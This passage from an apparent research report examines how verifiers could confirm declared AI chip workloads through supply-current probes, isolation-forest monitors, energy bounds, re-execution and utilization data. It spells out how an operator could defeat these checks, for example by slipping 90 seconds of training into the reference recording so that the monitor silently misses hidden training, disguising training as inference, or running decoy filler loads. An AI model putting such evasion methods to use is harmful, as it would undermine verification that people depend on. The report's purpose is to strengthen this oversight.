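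Nearly all of the variation in current during AI work was below 20,000 cycles a second, which is slow by electronic standards. Accuracy was still about 95% with only one sample in 256, so a verifier could use a much simpler recorder. Training was recognisable mostly by a brief dip in current when the chip updates the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic circuits are less busy and draw less current.

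Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested a classifier on each disguise after fitting it to recordings of the other three. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the hardest one. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip raised the hardest disguise's detection rate to at least 98%. They designed that rule after studying the disguise, so 98% is probably optimistic for a new one. In the examples they report, disguised training ran 28% to 69% more slowly than an undisguised run.

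A probe has practical drawbacks that telemetry lacks. Someone has to install one on each monitored chip, protect it from tampering and probably keep a permanent presence at the site. At a site with tens of thousands of chips, the verifier would presumably monitor a random sample. All the recordings came from one H200, so they don't show how well the classifier would work on another H200, let alone on a different model of chip.

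### A model that learns only the declared work

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they depend on the verifier having the right examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach. The model learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, with the same type of probe and a small AI model of 168 million weights. The declared work was of three kinds: reading prompts, generating text and idling. The monitor works as follows:

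1. It divides the current into five-second windows and describes each window with 25 numbers, such as how the signal is spread over different frequencies and how regularly the current rises and falls. None of these depends on the overall size of the current.
2. An isolation forest, fitted only to recordings of declared work, gives each window a score for how unusual it is. The forest consists of 500 trees, and each tree splits the windows at random values until it has separated them. An unusual window ends up alone after a few splits, while a typical one takes many. The score is 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *h* is the average number of splits that the window needs and *c* is the number expected for a data set of that size. Scores closer to 1 mean less like the declared work.
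3. A second set of recordings, half text generation and half idling, fixes the threshold. Kimpson set it so that 5% of the windows in these recordings score higher, which gave a threshold of 0.629.
4. A new window starts every second. The alarm comes on when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and goes off after five in a row that don't.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including disguised ones, though it had seen no training beforehand. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training among declared inference in 188 usable episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes, and the monitor detected all of them with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began. Kimpson counted these as detections as long as the monitor was mostly quiet between episodes, which seems reasonable but slightly weakens the result.

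The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips would produce about 113 false alarms an hour. The true rate is very uncertain, because the chip was idle for nearly all of those hours. Kimpson tested declared text generation for less than half an hour and saw no false alarms, which is compatible with a rate of up to about six an hour.

Scores for declared work ranged from 0.39 to 0.68, slightly overlapping the range for everything else, 0.66 to 0.71. Recordings from a single day were also an inadequate reference. In an exploratory test with short references, each taken from one session, the model flagged 29% of the same text generation work when it ran on other days. A real operator's reference would have to cover many models and a changing mix of customers. Kimpson did not test how quickly the recording work would grow.

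### When the reference recording is wrong

The verifier records the reference on the operator's chips, while the operator controls what runs on them. If the reference entirely omits a type of declared work, the mistake is obvious. When the reference included only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

If its reference data is corrupted, the monitor can fail without warning. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold. Detection of the best-hidden training run fell from 100% to zero, and the monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed. The 18 training windows made up just over 5% of the total and had the highest scores, so the threshold rose to their level, and hidden training with similar scores no longer exceeded it.

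The monitor also failed silently when training workloads made up 7% of the other part of the reference, the recordings from which the model learns what is normal. It missed an ordinary training run completely. An honest mistake can be just as damaging. When Kimpson included idling in the recordings that set the threshold but left it out of the ones the model learned from, the threshold rose to 0.786 and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes.

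A verifier can check for silent failures by running some training on the chip and confirming that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the mistake with idling, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training in that case. It would not have exposed the 90 seconds of added training, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed only the better-hidden kind. The test therefore has to use work that resembles the declared work about as closely as a cheat's would.

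Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and compares the problem to one in nuclear disarmament. Inspectors can check warheads against a template, but they must first be sure the template came from a real warhead.

### Idle chips and work that nobody needs

Idling is easy to see in all of these readings if they are genuine. Power drops, SM activity falls to zero and the current looks different. Whether a monitor raises an alarm depends on what the operator has declared. Kimpson's complete monitor accepts an idle chip at any time because idling was on the list of declared work, so an idle decoy would pass. The monitor with only text generation in its reference was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so it would have caught the decoy. Kimpson counts these alarms as a failure because the chip was allowed to idle, but a verifier would want them if the operator had declared that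 a particular job was running at that hour. To catch idle decoys, the verifier should compare each hour's current with a reference for the job declared for that hour, and allow for the short pauses that any real service has.

The monitor also detected crude synthetic loads. On the test day, Kimpson ran 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work, including matrix multiplication, memory-heavy programs and loads with an artificial rhythm, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of that time. An operator that declared inference but ran this kind of filler would very likely trigger an investigation, at least on a chip with a probe and a reliable reference.

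For comparison, Kimpson tested a classifier built like Gargiulo and Kulp's, and it raised no alarm on the same non-AI work. Its first stage correctly set the work aside as non-AI, and only its second stage, which detects training, can raise an alarm. A verifier worried about decoys could raise the alarm after the first stage instead. Gargiulo and Kulp achieved 97% accuracy across training, inference and non-AI work, which suggests that this would catch plain filler. However, their disguises all made training look like inference, and nobody has measured how often filler disguised as AI work passes.

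The difficult case is filler that consists of real AI calculations. Some of Kimpson's training runs discarded every update, so the chip did the work of training but the model never improved. The monitor flagged every window of these runs, just as it did for training that kept its updates. This is weak evidence that the two look the same, since the monitor also flags matrix multiplication and its scores don't distinguish one kind of undeclared work from another. But there is a strong physical argument that they do, because the probe responds to the calculations, which are nearly identical whether or not the updates are kept. If an operator declared a training run but discarded the updates, a monitor with ordinary training in its reference would very probably accept it.

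Gargiulo and Kulp ran each workload in a loop to record the current, and presumably nobody needed the trained models or the inference output. Their "genuine" training was therefore arguably a synthetic load itself, and the classifier correctly labeled it as training.

An operator could also avoid the comparison with real work by running a synthetic load while the verifier records the reference. The monitor's reference for the declared work would then be the synthetic load, and the monitor would flag the real job if it ever ran. To prevent this, a witness would have to check both that no hidden training takes place and that the job produces what the operator says it produces, for example by supplying some of the prompts and looking at the answers.

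Researchers could test decoys without new equipment. They could declare a set of jobs, run only some of them, and fill the remaining time with idling, non-AI work or purposeless AI work, then measure how often the monitor accepts each substitute. Existing experiments suggest that the monitor would catch nearly all of the idling and non-AI work. They give no reason to expect it to catch the purposeless AI work, because a chip draws the same current whether or not anyone will use the model.

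## What a power record can prove and what re-execution adds

A power record might show how much a chip computed, because every operation uses energy, but it can't show whether anyone will use the results. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computation could go undetected at a given power reading, and found that a meter alone sets only a weak limit on this amount. A decoy fleet poses the opposite problem, too little real computation, and a meter helps detect this in only some cases.

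### From watts to operations

At any moment, a chip's power *P* has two parts:

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀

*F* is the number of arithmetic operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation uses, and *P*₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws without computing. The meter measures only *P*, so the same reading could come from a given number of operations or from half as many that each use twice the energy.

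The energy per operation, *r*, varies because a chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch. Multiplying zeros switches few of them, and numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits. Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. The energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, mostly because of the format. If the verifier can confirm the declared format, as they assume, the range narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules for 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI.

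Now suppose that over some period the operator declares *N* operations and secretly runs *X* more. The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could explain, and honest work might have had the highest cost per operation, *r*₂, and the highest overhead. A cheat would instead do the declared work at the lowest cost, *r*₁, keep the overhead low, and spend the difference on hidden operations that cost *q* each. If *S* is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead energy, the energy cap is:

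*X* ≤ [(*r*₂ − *r*₁) × *N* + *S*] / *q*

Hidden work also has to fit on the chip. Let *M* be the most operations that the chip could perform in the period in the declared format, and *h* = *N*/*M* the share of this capacity that the declared work takes up. The rest of the time is free for hidden work, possibly in a faster format. If that format runs *γ* times as fast, the capacity cap is:

*X* ≤ *γ* × (1 − *h*) × *M*

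The bound β is the smaller of the two caps, divided by *M*:

β = min{ *h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*q* + *S*/(*q* × *M*), *γ* × (1 − *h*) }

A β of 1 means that the meter can't exclude hidden work equal to the chip's entire capacity in the declared format.

For example, an A100 declared to be doing 16-bit work has a published peak of *M* = 312 trillion operations in one second. If *h* is 0.42, the declared work is 131 trillion operations, and an energy uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation comes to 143 joules. The overhead of an A100 in various idle states ranged from 60 to 101 watts, including a 5% tolerance for the sensor, so *S* adds 41 joules. The hidden work that used the least energy, 8-bit multiplication of zeros, took at least 0.51 picojoules per operation. The 184 spare joules could therefore power about 361 trillion hidden operations. The chip runs 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit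 work (*γ* = 2), so it could fit about 362 trillion hidden operations into the free 58% of the second. Both caps are about 1.16 times *M*.

That is the worst case, because with less declared work the cheat has less energy to spare, and with more, less time. The figure combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and nobody has shown that one schedule can achieve all three. To find out how much a real cheat could hide, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same declared work. One run used data that took more energy to process, while the other used data that took less and put the saved energy into hidden 8-bit work. The cheating run passed the energy test while hiding up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

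The verifier can lower the bound β to 0.34 by repeating the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy, but only if it also knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. No verifier can establish that speed independently today, and without it β stays at about 1. Assumptions about the cheating lower β further. It is 0.071 if the hidden work resembles one of two pieces of a language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and 0.059 if the chip also has the overhead of a chip already at work.

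At that lowest figure, a meter would be a strong check on covert compute. But all of these results come from A100s and from the chip's own energy counter, which is an imperfect guide to what an outside meter would show. No such bound exists yet for a whole site, where an operator could also choose how to spread the work across chips.

### A ceiling on work but no floor

The bound holds only if the declared work really ran, which isn't the case for a decoy fleet. Kimpson and colleagues assume that it ran and ask only what else did. They acknowledge that a power meter can't confirm this assumption and leave that to re-execution and similar methods. Their test also raises an alarm only when the energy total is too high, so a verifier who used it unchanged would accept a completely idle fleet.

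The same measurements can also support the opposite test, because energy limits how much of the declared work could have run. Each 16-bit operation added at least 0.76 picojoules to an A100's consumption, even with the data that required the least energy. (The 1.10 picojoules in the worked case includes a share of the idle power, so using it here would count that power twice.) A chip that performs 131 trillion operations a second would therefore draw at least 100 watts for arithmetic and 60 for overhead. If the operator declares that much work and the meter reads 90 watts, the chip didn't do all of that work.

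This test fails for light loads. An A100's overhead can reach 101 watts, and an honest chip with low overhead must use about 17% of its arithmetic capacity before its minimum power exceeds 101 watts. If the operator can also choose a low clock speed, which allows a lower voltage, the threshold could rise to about 25%. This matters because a chip generating text often spends much of its time waiting for its memory, so its arithmetic utilization can be low even when customers keep it busy. Memory traffic also takes power, so a verifier would do better with a minimum measured for the particular job.

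High power readings are much less informative than low ones. A reading of 300 watts shows that the chip, or something else on the same meter, was busy. The chip may have run the declared job, a different job or useless arithmetic. It could also have run about half of the declared operations on data that took twice as much energy per operation. An energy record can therefore limit how much of the declared work could have run, but it can't show that the chip did any useful work.

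### The rhythm of training at the site's meter

An energy total leaves out how power changes from second to second. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power, roughly once a second. A meter on a building's power supply might detect this pattern without probes on individual chips.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested the idea in simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They took their model of training power from earlier electricity grid research, which drew on published measurements, and built the inference model themselves. They haven't checked the inference model against recordings from a real site, so the detection rates are predictions.

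The difficulty is that the rhythm wanders. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link slows the whole run. The detector follows the rhythm as it moves:

1. It divides a five-minute power record into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. It compares each strength with the median for that piece and takes the logarithm of the ratio.
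3. It looks for the sequence of frequencies, one per piece, with the highest score. The score is the sum of the logarithms minus one point for every step of 1/16 of a cycle per second that the frequency moves between pieces, all divided by 36.
4. It reports training if the score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of simulated inference records exceed.

With a meter that took 20 readings a second, the detector caught at least 96% of training records, even when the rhythm varied a lot. A simpler search for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it varied moderately. Kimpson and colleagues also found that two readings a second were enough, as long as each reading averaged the power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

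With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute record, an honest inference site would trigger about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 records. Combining records over time works better. The most successful disguise, which varied the amount of work in each training step, hid 73% of the five-minute records, but a test that combined a full day of records still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small real experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same standard.

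In an appendix, Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that train nothing but have a rhythm similar to training: complete training steps with the update discarded, the same calculations without an update step, a repetitive non-AI program, a power controller that switches up and down, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. Three classifiers each labelled at least 97% of the records from every load as training. The main analysis leaves out deliberate decoys because imitating training does not help an operator hide a training run. Such decoys are still useful to an operator that needs an alibi.

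The result for discarded updates was inevitable, since the simulation used the same power model for them as for real training. That choice is reasonable, but it means the simulation adds no evidence that the two look the same. The result for regular inference is more worrying in practice, because an honest site running it could trigger the alarm.

A verifier might learn more about decoys from the absence of a rhythm in power draw than from its presence. If an operator declares a large training run and the meter shows no rhythm for hours, the chips may be idle or running a steady filler load. The verifier would first need to rule out innocent explanations, such as batteries that smooth the site's demand or a training method in which chips don't wait for each other.

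### Commit, sample, re-run and compare

To establish the minimum amount of work the chips did, a verifier has to examine the work itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of compute accounting in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier re-runs part of that work elsewhere. The aim is to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Someone looking for decoys would use the same register to check that the explained hours are genuine.

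The operator could rewrite such a register after the fact unless something fixes its contents early. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to do this even between rival states. It works in four steps:

1. **Commit.** A device on the network cable calculates hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same one. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and a list of which job each part belongs to.
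2. **Sample.** Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
3. **Re-run.** The operator supplies the matching data, the model and its settings to an isolated set of computers at the site. These confirm that the data fit the hashes and then repeat the calculation.
4. **Compare.** A simpler device, which the verifier trusts, compares the new result with the recorded one. The computers that repeat the calculation never receive the recorded answer, so they can't copy it.

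Each side re-runs the calculation on its own equipment, and nothing leaves the isolated environment unless the results agree. An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the data match but the calculation gives a different answer, the two sides investigate.

Random sampling reduces the amount of computation that must be repeated. If a share *f* of the declared jobs would fail the check, the chance of finding at least one in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 5% of jobs false, 59 samples give a 95% chance. In a decoy fleet, the false share would usually be much larger. In the earlier example of a site that declared 600,000 chip-hours and ran only 50,000, two samples would give a 99% chance if all jobs were the same size and the jobs that never ran had left no valid results.

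That last condition matters because a job run on undeclared chips elsewhere still leaves valid results, so re-running it would find nothing wrong.

### Small numerical differences

Two honest runs of the same job can give slightly different results. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. AI chips may add in a different order depending on the chip model, the software and how many requests they process together. In text generation, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the rest of the two answers may then have little in common.

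Software can force every chip to add numbers in the same order. Cankaya mentions Verde, a system that does this with 32-bit numbers and has produced identical results on several Nvidia chips. This could slow the operator's original run, which has to follow the same rules. An A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers and 19.5 trillion for standard 32-bit ones. The slowdown would be smaller than this gap suggests for work limited mainly by memory speed.

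The verifier can instead accept small differences. For text, it can feed the recorded answer back into the model and check whether each word was a likely choice, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. A loose tolerance might let an operator run a version of the declared model that uses slightly less compute without being caught. This matters less for detecting decoys, since an answer from a job that never ran is unlikely to be close to what the model would produce.

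If one honest job in 1,000 fails the comparison and the verifier checks 300 a day, a false alarm occurs about every three days. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, but that a cheat could blame its failed checks on faulty equipment if nobody investigates them. The parties would have to measure the usual failure rate in advance and agree on what happens after an alarm.

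### Training, inference and cryptographic proofs

Inference is easier to check than training because a verifier can repeat one answer, using its prompt, the model and the settings, without repeating the others. The check can also be faster than the original run, since a model produces an answer one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the answer can process all its tokens together.

Training is harder to check by re-execution because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The operator has to save the order of the training data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the other values needed to resume training. Researchers call this record a proof-of-learning. The verifier picks a stretch between two checkpoints, repeats it, and checks that the result is close to the second checkpoint. If a run has 1,000 stretches of equal length,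 repeating 59 of them takes about 6% of the original computation. Rounding differences grow along each stretch, so shorter stretches are easier to compare but require storing more checkpoints.

Re-execution would expose a decoy that power meters can't detect, in which chips run training computations but discard the updates. When the verifier repeats a stretch of the training, its result won't match the operator's next checkpoint. To pass, the operator has to keep the updates, which means it is really training a model, even if nobody wants that model.

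The verifier also needs access to the training data and the weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart call a computing site that both sides trust with such material "a tall order". Cankaya's design tries to avoid needing one by keeping the data on the operator's premises and letting each side rely on its own equipment. But training involves much faster traffic between servers than inference does, so the monitored group might have to include the whole training cluster, or the verifier might have to monitor the fast internal links as well.

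Zero-knowledge proofs let a verifier check an answer without seeing the model's weights. The operator commits to its weights and supplies a mathematical proof that the answer follows from the declared model design with those weights. Producing the proof is slow, and one existing system needs up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights.

A valid proof is also weaker evidence of the amount of work done than it may seem. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a provider can declare a large model, do only the computation of a much smaller one, and still produce valid proofs. The proofs are sound and the answers do follow from the committed weights, but those weights can make most of the declared calculation unnecessary. The result applies only when the weights are secret and the verifier has no trusted reference for them.

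Ordinary re-execution can also credit an operator with far more work than its chips did if the verifier converts each correct answer into chip-hours using the model's declared size. The verifier should examine the weights during the re-run or rely on measurements of the computation involved.

Proof-of-useful-work schemes try to make the arithmetic of an AI job double as evidence that somebody performed it. According to Kimpson and colleagues, they provide a lower bound on declared work only. This makes them a poor tool for finding covert compute, but for decoys they supply a lower bound that a power meter does not. "Useful" means only that the arithmetic can serve a purpose besides the proof, so an operator could presumably earn the same credit by multiplying matrices that nobody needs.

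### Tying results to chips and to a time

A correct result counts against the decoy hypothesis only if it came from the registered chips during the declared hours. The time is easier to verify than which chips were used. The verifier records when it receives each hash, so the data must have existed by then. To show that the operator didn't prepare the answer long before, the verifier can add an unpredictable input to the work, such as a new prompt sent through an ordinary customer account.

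To establish where the computation ran, Cankaya relies on physical control of the cables. The servers sit inside a guarded perimeter, and the monitored link is their only connection to the outside. An answer that leaves through that link was either produced inside the perimeter or sent in earlier. The device also hashes incoming traffic, so a finished answer or checkpoint from another site would be part of the record. The verifier should be able to recompute nearly everything that comes out from what went in, and a group of servers that merely passed on results from elsewhere would break that rule.

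It is uncertain how well this rule would work in a real data centre, and Cankaya asks engineers for their views. The same cables carry software updates, file transfers and maintenance sessions, all of which need an explanation. The method also links a job to a group of perhaps a few hundred chips rather than to a single chip. The verifier would still have to get a signed reply from every chip in the group and make sure the group contains no unregistered chips.

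Timed queries of a chip's memory could narrow this down. If a server is supposed to be running a certain model, the verifier can request a random part of the model's weights and time the response. By Cankaya's estimates, a server reads its own main memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds. The delay could therefore indicate whether the weights are in that server or in another one in the same building. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a network. Passing the test would also show only that the server held the model, not that it used it.

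A signature from the chip on each result would link the two more directly, but Nvidia's current attestation covers only firmware and configuration. For now, when the verifier re-runs a sampled job, it can measure the energy used and check that the registered chips drew at least that much, within a margin, at the declared time. An operator whose answers came from elsewhere would then also have to run a synthetic load on the registered chips.

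Nobody has yet built a complete version of this arrangement and tested it against attacks. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. It also needs guards, inspections and an operator that agrees to the whole arrangement. An operator might plausibly agree under a treaty, but a cloud company that bought chips under ordinary export rules is much less likely to.

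### Repeated and pointless work

An operator can pass re-execution without running repeated work again, by saving an answer and sending it whenever the same prompt arrives. The saved answer will still be correct when the verifier checks it. Honest services also do this to save money, but it is deceptive if the operator declares the full chip-hours for every repeat. A power reading would expose this if the chips were idle, and the verifier could also look for duplicates among the sampled jobs. Neither check would help much if the operator varied the prompts slightly and ran them all.

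At that point the chips are really performing the declared calculations at the declared time, the results match, and the energy use is right. A training run on worthless data, or one whose model the operator deletes afterwards, would also pass these checks. Cankaya suggests that software in the isolated environment could examine the content of the sampled jobs, mainly to look for forbidden uses. The software might detect thousands of nonsensical prompts, but it would struggle to recognise a properly executed training run that nobody had a reason to start.

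How much this matters depends on what the decoy is for. An operator that needs an alibi has to show that a particular model was trained on the registered chips. If the verifier controls the cables and samples the training record, filler won't show that, and the operator would have to repeat the actual training run on the registered chips, paying for it a second time.

An operator that only wants to justify surplus chips has a much easier task, because any job will do. It can declare a pointless training run, carry it out and pass every check described here. Its declaration would be true, since all the declared work ran on the registered chips, but the verifier would still have no evidence that anyone wanted the result.

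## How busy honest AI fleets are

An operator whose registered chips are idle will probably say it has too few customers or that the building isn't ready. This will often be true, because honest operators leave many of their chips idle for long periods. Some also run useless computation to steady the power draw of their training runs. A verifier therefore has to know how common both practices are among honest operators before treating either as a sign of a decoy.

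### One fleet counted six ways

Much of the disagreement about how busy chips are arises because people count different things. An operator may have installed a chip without switching it on, or switched it on without allocating it to a job. An allocated chip may have no program loaded, or a program that is waiting for something. Even an active chip usually does much less arithmetic than it could.

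Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, studied a university cluster in the middle of this range. They took readings every second from 756 Nvidia GPUs for 31 days in early 2026. In jobs of at least two hours, allocated chips had no program loaded for 24% of the time, sometimes because the job was still downloading a model. For another 15%, a program was loaded but the chip did almost nothing for at least five seconds at a stretch. The chips were active for the remaining 61%.

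Suppose that an operator has 1,000 chips, has switched on 900 and allocated 800, and that its jobs behave like those in the university cluster. Suppose also that active chips reach 40% of their peak arithmetic rate, a plausible figure for a large training run. On average, the fleet then scores as follows:

| What the operator counts | Chips | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 1,000 | 100% |
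| Powered | 900 | 90% |
| Allocated | 800 | 80% |
| Allocated, with a program loaded | 608 | 61% |
| Active | 488 | 49% |
| Arithmetic done, as an equivalent number of chips at peak rate | 195 | 20% |

An operator could call almost any of these figures its utilization, so an advertised 80% and a verifier's measurement of 20% may both be correct for the same week.

This confusion occurs in practice. In July 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reported a Chinese ministry figure of 71.4% for rack occupancy, the share of rack space that holds equipment, at computing facilities nationwide. Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* called the same figure a "utilization rate". At a conference that November, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, argued for reporting racked, allocated and effectively used chips separately, according to Yicai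 Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

Active chips fall short of their peak partly because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Operators may also limit the chips' power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 chips. Each chip can draw 1,200 watts, but Meta first planned for a limit of 960 watts and then raised it to 1,020. Meta projected that limiting each chip to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5% and let the site power more chips, increasing the total work done by 9%. A verifier who expected a busy chip to draw 1,200 watts would wrongly conclude that Meta was leaving 15% of its capacity idle.

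### Idle time within jobs

Chips used for research have some of the lowest utilization figures. Half of the jobs that *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) examined on a research cluster averaged below 5% SM utilization, a measure of how much of the chip is at work. *NotebookOS* (2025) examined three months of interactive sessions, in which researchers write and run code a piece at a time. Chips stay reserved while the researchers read and think, and they were idle for over 81% of the reserved time. Nearly 70% of the chips went unused for the whole session.

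Chips that serve customers are also idle much of the time, because requests come in bursts and the model has to stay loaded between them. In the university cluster, chips serving live requests were idle for 61% of the time a program was loaded, compared with 12% to 13% for training and large-batch inference. Lei and colleagues also replayed request records derived from OpenAI, Qwen and Microsoft's Azure, and found idle shares from 14% for a Qwen chat service to 76% for coding requests on Azure. Each replay lasted 30 minutes and used the same model on the same type of chip, so the results show that long gaps are normal but don't measure how idle those companies' own chips are.

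A chip can draw much more power while its program waits for work than when no program is running. One L40S, a mid-range data-centre chip, drew about 110 watts while its program waited and about 35 watts after the program ended. In a longer test, power stayed high for more than half an hour of waiting. An operator could therefore load a model onto every chip, serve nobody, and still have power readings well above the baseline, as an honest service with few customers would.

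Fleets that do the same work can also use very different amounts of energy. Lei and colleagues moved a load from eight chips onto fewer, leaving the rest almost unused. Energy use fell to 56% of its earlier level while average SM utilization hardly changed, although the slowest replies took much longer. A verifier who knows only a fleet's average utilization can't predict its electricity use accurately.

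Memory use varies widely too. *Harvest* (2026) cites an average of 43% for a cloud provider's inference cluster. In another cluster, used to develop language models, half of the chips used more than 75% of their memory.

Demand also depends on the time of day. Zheng said that capacity is tight at peak hours and idle off-peak, with no time-of-day pricing to even out demand, but Yicai Global reported no figures from him. A fleet that claims to serve ordinary customers in one region should be less busy at night, but one that serves customers worldwide or saves its batch jobs for the night might not be.

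### Chips waiting for power, parts or neighbours

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his problem was now power rather than chip supply, according to Redmondmag (2025). He said he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" for lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to receive them, but did not say how many. Microsoft has a strong incentive to use the chips it pays for and still had some sitting idle, so unused chips in storage are not suspicious in themselves.

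But Nadella's explanation doesn't fit an idle decoy very well. A chip without power can't answer a location check, so a verifier would record a missing reply and have to inspect the warehouse. A shortage of power doesn't explain why chips that answer every check from a fully supplied hall never run a job. (A site with a small electricity connection might be able to keep all its chips switched on but not run them all at once. Its contract with the electricity company would show that limit.)

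Even in a working data centre, free chips may be in the wrong places. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarises a study of production records from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. It attributes the gap between requested and used capacity mainly to idle chips that are scattered across machines, lack matching processors, are too far apart on the network or are reserved. A training job that needs 512 closely connected chips can't use 600 free ones spread around the building.

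Large training runs also stop unexpectedly. Their chips work in step, so a single failure can leave thousands idle until the operator fixes the fault and reloads the last checkpoint. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) lists failures, along with starting, stopping and saving checkpoints, among the events that move a cluster between peak and idle power. An operator may also keep spare machines switched on to shorten the interruption, and these look like idle decoys until something breaks. Failures and spares could plausibly explain why a whole fleet is idle for hours, or a small part of it for months, but not why most of it is idle for months.

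### Data centres built ahead of demand

China has the largest documented surplus. In July 2025, four people told Reuters that its data centres were running at about 20% to 30% utilization, according to Malay Mail (2025). TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* relayed MIT Technology Review's report, taken from local publications, that up to 80% of new capacity was idle. Neither estimate came with a clear definition of use.

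The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute affiliated with the industry ministry, found that AI data centres supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reported this figure alongside an estimate of about 30% average utilization from a research institute of the server maker Inspur. These newer figures don't show that use has risen since the Reuters story, because they may not measure the same thing.

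Much of this surplus has an ordinary explanation. Local governments report investment, racks and computing capacity to their superiors, while companies care about chip-hours and the cost of running a model. A centre can therefore succeed politically before it has any customers. Equipment filled less than 20% of the racks in one new hall in western China that was planned for 100,000 domestic chips. Reuters also quoted a project manager as saying that investors built without considering real needs because they expected the government and state-owned firms to buy the capacity.

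Utilization varies widely between centres. 郭 (2026) reported in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that centres with around 10,000 chips typically had over 70% of their racks occupied but only 25% to 40% of their server capacity in use. Among centres with around 1,000 chips, the best reached 60% to 85%, while most state-owned or western ones reached 25% to 45%. Some western centres are too far from customers for services that need quick replies, with delays to Shanghai of up to 100 milliseconds.

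The type of chip matters even more for detecting decoys. According to 郭, centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips were running at close to full load and had already sold their new capacity, while most centres with lesser-known brands stood idle. Alibaba's chief executive said that hardly a card in its cloud was idle. These claims are about demand, and chips in use may still run far below their peak arithmetic rate. But export controls cover the chips that customers want most, so a lack of customers is a less convincing excuse for an idle fleet of advanced Nvidia chips than the national average of 30% suggests.

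### Filler load in honest training runs

Some honest operators also run a synthetic load to steady their power demand, for reasons explained in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Each time the chips in a large run pause together to exchange results, an H100's power drops by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). With tens of thousands of chips, a site's demand can swing by tens of megawatts, with most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. If the swings match a natural frequency of a turbine shaft or a long transmission line, the oscillation can grow and damage equipment. Electricity companies may therefore limit how far and how fast a site's demand can change.

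Microsoft's Firefly software monitors a chip's activity, runs matrix multiplications when the real work pauses, and stops them when the work resumes. It could raise a chip's power draw to its full rated level, and it slowed the training job by less than 5%.

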